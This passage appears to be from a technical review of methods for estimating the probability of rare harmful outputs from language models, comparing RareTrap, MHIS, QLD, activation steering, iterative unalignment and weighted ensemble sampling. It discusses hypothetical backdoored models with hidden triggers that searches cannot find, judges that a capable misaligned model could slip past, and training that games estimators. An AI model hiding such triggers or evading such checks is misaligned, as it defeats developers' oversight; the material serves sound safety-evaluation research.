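RareTrap's events are far more common than the MHIS targets. For the last row of the table, 3,700 naive draws would produce 0.9 hits on average, with a relative error of about 110%. RareTrap's error would be about 17% if all its samples were independent. Naive sampling would need about 140,000 queries to match that. At the same rate of 900 new queries per level, RareTrap would need only 8,200 queries for an event with probability 10⁻⁹, but the walks may not mix well enough for an event that rare.

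Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, two for each event, and ran RareTrap five times in each case. The average of the five runs always fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling, and so did most individual runs. They limit their accuracy claims to the range of probabilities these comparisons cover.

Correlation between samples could make the true error larger than 17%. The 900 new samples at each level come from 100 walks with about nine new states each, and neighbouring states resemble each other. If those 900 samples were only as informative as 300 independent ones, the error would be about 27%. The repeated runs suggest indirectly that correlation did not increase the error much, since it would have added to the spread between runs.

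More indirect evidence comes from response lengths calculated only from newly accepted prompts. In the OLMo example, the median length rose from 69 tokens in the initial sample to 651 and then 4,159 at the next two levels, so the walks kept finding long responses rather than just repeating old ones. But neither result measures the autocorrelation, and an accepted move can even leave all 40 prompt tokens unchanged, because many nearby points map to the same prompt.

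RareTrap's estimate may be biased because its levels are adaptive and its scores are not continuous. Two responses can have the same length, and Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation does not correct for such ties. If 300 of 1,000 samples reached a level because many were tied at the threshold, the correct factor would be 0.3, but the formula would use 0.1, making the estimate three times too low. Counting the samples that pass, as Webb and colleagues do, would avoid this error.

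## When sampling over inputs can work, and when it cannot

RareTrap and MHIS use different scores and different walks, but neither can give a positive estimate until it reaches a prompt that triggers the event. The case for searching over inputs rests on four premises:

1. A program can draw prompts from p and compare their probabilities.
2. A program can check whether an output shows the target event.
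3. The target logit, or some other score, tends to rise as a prompt gets closer to triggering the event.
4. The search can reach the important triggers within the available number of model calls.

The experiments on small transformers satisfy the first two by design. The other two depend on the model and the behaviour.

### Prompts with known probabilities

Wu and Hilton list the use of independent tokens as one of two main limits of their experiments. ITGIS requires independence because it tilts each position separately, but for MHIS it is mainly a convenience. The MHIS proposal uses the probability of every possible token at the chosen position, and with independent tokens the program can look these up in a fixed list. If p were a language model, computing the exact list would require scoring the whole prompt once for each candidate token.

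They suggest using a separate generative model to produce the prompts. A language model assigns every text an exact probability, the product of its next-token probabilities, so the program could still compute q(x′)/q(x). The proposal could draw tokens from a cruder distribution, such as overall token frequencies tilted by the gradient, because the acceptance ratio corrects for any proposal with known probabilities. Each step would also need a pass through the generative model. A more serious problem is that most one-word changes make a realistic sentence unrealistic. If a typical change makes the text 1,000 times less probable and doesn't change the target logit, the walk accepts it about once in 1,000 attempts.

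Prompts from real users are harder, because a developer can sample them from logs but cannot compute their probabilities. Fitting a generative model to the logs would supply those probabilities, but the estimate would then describe the fitted model's prompts rather than real users' prompts. Hilton also mentioned distributions that are easy to define but infeasible to sample, such as all inputs that a cryptographic hash function maps to a long string of zeros. An estimator that analysed the model's internals might handle such a distribution, but MHIS could not, because it would never find a starting prompt.

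### Events that a program can check

The other main limit is that the target event is a single token at temperature 0. Wu and Hilton expect the behaviours that matter to involve long generated texts or actions in the outside world, such as making and carrying out a plan. A second model could check for many of these behaviours by judging the output, as in their buggy-code example.

The judge's false alarms become a problem when the behaviour is very rare. Suppose a model gives a harmful response to one prompt in a billion, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 100,000. The probability of a flagged response is then about 10⁻⁵, so even a perfect estimate overstates the probability of harm by a factor of 10,000. People could review the flagged responses, but only about one in 10,000 would be harmful. Missed cases matter less if they are random, since a judge that misses 20% of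 harmful responses makes the estimate only 20% too low. But they may not be random, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm in ways the judge does not detect.

Long responses also increase the compute the walk needs. If each response has 500 tokens, the model has to generate about 49 million tokens over the 98,304 steps of one MHIS estimate, and the judge has to read all of them. Because a response is a series of discrete choices, the judge's verdict has no gradient with respect to the prompt, so the MHIS proposal needs a different score to guide it.

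### Scores that rise on the way to the event

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* discusses an AI agent that deletes important data through a combination of tool calls. Whether this has happened has a clear yes-or-no answer, but that answer cannot guide a search until a deletion occurs. The ideal score would be the probability that the event will happen, given the text so far. Before the first token, this score equals μ, the probability we want to estimate. Training a model to predict the score would require examples of the event, and ordinary sampling produces only about one per 1/μ runs.

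The paper therefore separates the event from the score that guides the search, which it calls a surrogate. A good surrogate varies even when the event does not occur, and raising it makes the event more likely. It should also be high for all the important ways the event can happen. If it is low for a whole class of failures, samples from that class will be rare and have huge weights. By contrast, a surrogate that is also high for some harmless outputs only wastes samples. For example, if an agent needs elevated permissions to delete the data, a surrogate could be based on the delete command alone, which is necessary for the event and easier to score than the whole sequence of actions.

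MHIS could also use a surrogate. Its estimate remains valid if any bounded score s(x) replaces the target logit, with exp(−s(x)/T) as the weight. One candidate is the log-probability that the model assigns to a fixed opening of a harmful reply, which has a gradient with respect to the prompt. With this score, the walk would tend to miss prompts that lead to harmful replies with a different opening.

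Some triggers may give no gradual signal. Hilton's model that changes its behaviour in the year 2032 might do so only when several details in the prompt all fit that year. A prompt with the right president but the wrong date would then give the sampler no more signal than a prompt with both wrong, just as a prompt with only one token of the two-token trigger gave no signal.

### A hash function has no useful path to the trigger

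Wu and Hilton describe a case where finding an input that triggers the behaviour is infeasible but estimating its probability is easy. Suppose a model applies SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function that turns any input into 256 bits, and the target event is one particular output. Changing a single bit of the input changes about half of the output bits in no usable pattern, so no prompt is nearly right. The best known approach is to keep trying inputs, which takes about 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁷⁷, attempts. But if we treat the output as random, the probability is 2⁻²⁵⁶.

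In a less extreme version, the event is that the hash starts with 30 zeros. If the output is random, this has probability 2⁻³⁰, or 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, about the same as for the rarest targets in the MHIS tests. With no score to guide it, a search of 98,304 prompts has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of finding a trigger, and if it finds none, its estimate is 0. Treating the output as random gives an estimate of 2⁻³⁰ instead. If p makes 2⁶⁰ inputs equally likely, about a billion of them are triggers, and this estimate should be correct to within a tiny fraction of a percent.

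The SHA-256 example shows that estimating a probability can be much easier than finding a trigger, though no one expects a language model to compute SHA-256 internally. Hilton imagines something similar for the 2032 model. Its internals might contain three neurons that each detect a different detail, and the model might misbehave only when all three fire. If each fires on one prompt in 1,000 and they are independent, the probability of misbehaviour is 10⁻⁹, and we can calculate this without seeing a prompt that makes all three fire.

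Such a calculation is reliable only if its assumption of randomness holds. Suppose the model stores the hash of a secret password and misbehaves when the hash of its input matches. If the password is eight lowercase letters and p draws eight such letters at random, the true probability is 1/26⁸, or about 5 × 10⁻¹². Treating the hash as random gives 10⁻⁷⁷, which is far too low because the stored hash was computed from a possible input. MHIS would also fail, because it would almost certainly return 0.

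### How QLD works without a trigger

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies an independence assumption to a real transformer. It uses the 512 activations that the model converts into logits in its final, linear step.

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 prompts drawn from p and record the activations for each.
2. Rescale the activations so that they have mean 0, equal variance and no correlation with each other.
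3. Consider the acceptance region, which contains all rescaled activation vectors that would give the target token the highest logit. Find the point in this region closest to 0, and call its direction d.
4. Split each recorded vector into a, its component along d, and b, the rest.
5. Combine every a with every b. The estimate is the fraction of these n² combinations that lie in the acceptance region.

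From 65,536 model calls, QLD gets n², or about 4.3 billion, combinations, so it can give positive estimates as low as 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The program can count the combinations in the acceptance region without checking each one. Each competing token rules out one side of a flat boundary, so the region is convex, and for any given b, the values of a that land in it form a single interval. After sorting the values of a, the program can quickly look up how many fall in that interval.

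The choice of d matters because recombining helps most when a and b contribute equally to the event. In Wu and Hilton's example with two independent normal variables, QLD would need about 32,000 samples for an event with probability 10⁻⁹ if the event depended on a + b, 100,000 if it depended on a + 2b, and a billion if it depended on a alone, which is no better than naive sampling. Since b has 511 dimensions and a has one, a randomly chosen direction would leave b with nearly all the influence. Using the direction of the closest accepted point gives much more influence to a. If the activations were normally distributed, this point would also be the most likely activation vector that produces the target token.

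According to Hilton, QLD came out of an attempt to model the logits as Gaussian. The Gaussian model described the tails poorly, but its most useful feature turned out to be splitting the activations into two independent parts. So QLD kept the split and used the recorded values instead of a Gaussian.

Rescaling makes a and b uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other. For example, suppose that on one prompt in 1,000 both are large, each with a random sign, and that on all other prompts both are close to 0. Their correlation is zero. If the event requires both to be large and positive, its true probability is 1/4,000. QLD treats them as independent and multiplies 1/2,000 by 1/2,000, which gives an estimate 1,000 times too low. If a and b were never large on the same prompt, QLD would give a positive estimate for an event that cannot happen.

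When Wu and Hilton ran QLD with far more than 65,536 samples, its accuracy improved at first but then levelled off, still worse than that of MHIS and ITGIS after the affine correction. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption, because an unequal split between a and b causes only random error, which should vanish with enough samples.

QLD also recombines only recorded values, so it would have nothing suitable to combine if the 2032 trigger produced activations unlike any in the sample. Hilton hopes for methods that make much more use of the earlier layers, where a condition such as "all three neurons fire" might be visible.

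### Training a model to lower the estimate

Wu and Hilton have another reason to prefer methods like QLD, even though importance sampling did better in their tests. A developer could train a model to lower its estimated probability of bad behaviour, for example by gradient descent. With importance sampling, only sampled inputs that trigger the behaviour contribute to the numerator of the estimate. Lowering the estimate therefore means finding triggers and training the model to respond to them differently, which is essentially adversarial training. This training does not target triggers that the search missed, because they add nothing to the estimate. QLD can give a positive estimate without finding a trigger, so training a model to lower QLD's estimate would be a new technique.

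This argument is about what an estimator can add to training, but an estimate can be useful even if it adds nothing there. Hilton himself said that black-box methods, which he says include MHIS, could be useful even if they fail in the worst case. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, developers need to know how often a failure occurs to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable and where to concentrate repairs and human oversight. After adversarial training, for example, an estimate could show whether the failure probability fell from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ or to 10⁻⁹.

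Measurement after training should use a different search from the one used in training. If a developer trains on the triggers that MHIS finds, a low MHIS estimate afterwards may only mean that the remaining triggers are harder for MHIS to find. Training against QLD carries a similar risk, because it could lower the estimate by making a and b more dependent without changing the true probability.

### When the randomness is in the response

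Three methods from 2026 keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often a randomly sampled response shows the event. Consider two models that each fail on one query in a million overall. Model A always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the others. Model B fails with probability one in a million on every prompt. A perfect fixed-prompt method tested on a thousand random prompts would almost certainly miss A's failures, but it would need only one prompt to measure B's failure rate. MHIS could find A's failures if its walks reached the right prompts. It would return 0 for B, because at temperature 0 the model gives only its most likely response.

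Real models resemble B to some extent. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. When they randomly sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful response.

#### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues (April 2026) estimate the probability of a harmful response to a single request by sampling from a less safe version of the model. To make this version, they subtract the model's average internal activations over safe examples from its average over unsafe ones, then add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model generates text. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Both are products of next-token probabilities,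 so there is no unknown constant, and the samples are independent, so there is no burn-in. To keep the weights moderate, the method can blend the two models' next-token probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens.

The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The comparison used 10,000 direct samples per request, so it cannot confirm much smaller estimates.

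The same experiments show why a result for one prompt is weak evidence about others. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the worst rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful response from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻³. MHIS can search for such wordings, whereas someone using a fixed-prompt method has to supply them. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their single-prompt estimates with methods like Wu and Hilton's that cover a distribution of prompts.

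#### Iterative unalignment

Iterative unalignment (September 2026) needs no examples of the behaviour. It slightly changes the model's parameters by gradient ascent on a surrogate objective, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The method adjusts this penalty during training according to how uneven the importance weights are. It then samples new responses from the altered model and computes their importance weights exactly, as Angell and colleagues do.

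*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* mostly estimates the probability that a given token appears anywhere in a response. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, the method used on average over 800 times less computation than direct sampling, even counting training. The surrogate was close to ideal in these tests because it was the log-probability of the target token. For events that required three tokens, the largest reduction in computation was 35-fold when the tokens had to appear in a fixed order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order, although these events were also more common.

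The paper also tests Dorman and colleagues' walk over completions on the single-token events. The walk used 1.38 times as much computation as an iterative unalignment estimate but produced no hits for events rarer than about 10⁻⁵. This suggests that learning a good sampling distribution can work better than searching with local changes. It does not show how a gradient-guided walk like MHIS would perform, because Dorman and colleagues' walk regenerates text without using gradients.

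Iterative unalignment can measure much rarer events in responses than direct sampling can, a task MHIS does not attempt. However, iterative unalignment does not show which other prompts would make the event common.

#### Weighted ensemble sampling

Weighted ensemble sampling (October 2026) generates many responses in parallel with the original, unaltered model and without a Markov chain. It pauses at intervals to group the unfinished texts, then gives every group about the same number of copies, whatever its total weight, and splits that weight among them. Suppose there are 100 texts with weight 0.01 each, and five of them look promising. After regrouping, 50 copies come from the promising texts and have weight 0.05/50 = 0.001 each, while the other 50 have weight 0.95/50 = 0.019 each. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that show the event.

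The estimate is unbiased for any way of grouping the texts, but a bad grouping makes it very noisy. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* tests this on a TinyStories model, where a toxic continuation of one prompt has a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Grouping by the toxicity score alone required about 2.6 times as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision, because it is hard to tell from a story's opening words whether it will turn toxic. Grouping first by the model's internal activations and later by the score required fewer than half as many samples as direct sampling.

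Even this better version is imprecise. With 14,336 samples, the standard deviation across 40 runs was 1.6 times the true probability, compared with about 2.4 times for direct sampling. The average of the runs was about 4% above the reference value, but this was partly luck, since an average of 40 such runs is typically off by about 25%. The reference value is itself based on only about 13 toxic stories. A clearer advantage is that only about 3% of runs returned 0, whereas 84% of direct sampling runs would return 0 with the same number of samples.

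Because all the text comes from the original model, a tester can also reuse the samples after broadening the definition of harm. When the paper lowered the toxicity threshold for another prompt, the versions that used internal activations gave estimates within about 2% of the reference, while two methods that had targeted their sampling at the original event gave estimates about 60% too low.

In principle, this method could also cover prompts. The program would generate the prompt from p token by token, continue with the model's response, and regroup the texts throughout. The proof of unbiasedness would still apply, because it only requires generating the text in order. In the two-token example, about ten of 10,000 prompts would contain token A at position 5. If the grouping separated out these ten and gave them 1,000 copies in total, about one copy would draw token B at position 20, compared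 with 0.01 expected hits from 10,000 naive draws. This only works if the model's activations show the presence of A before B is drawn.
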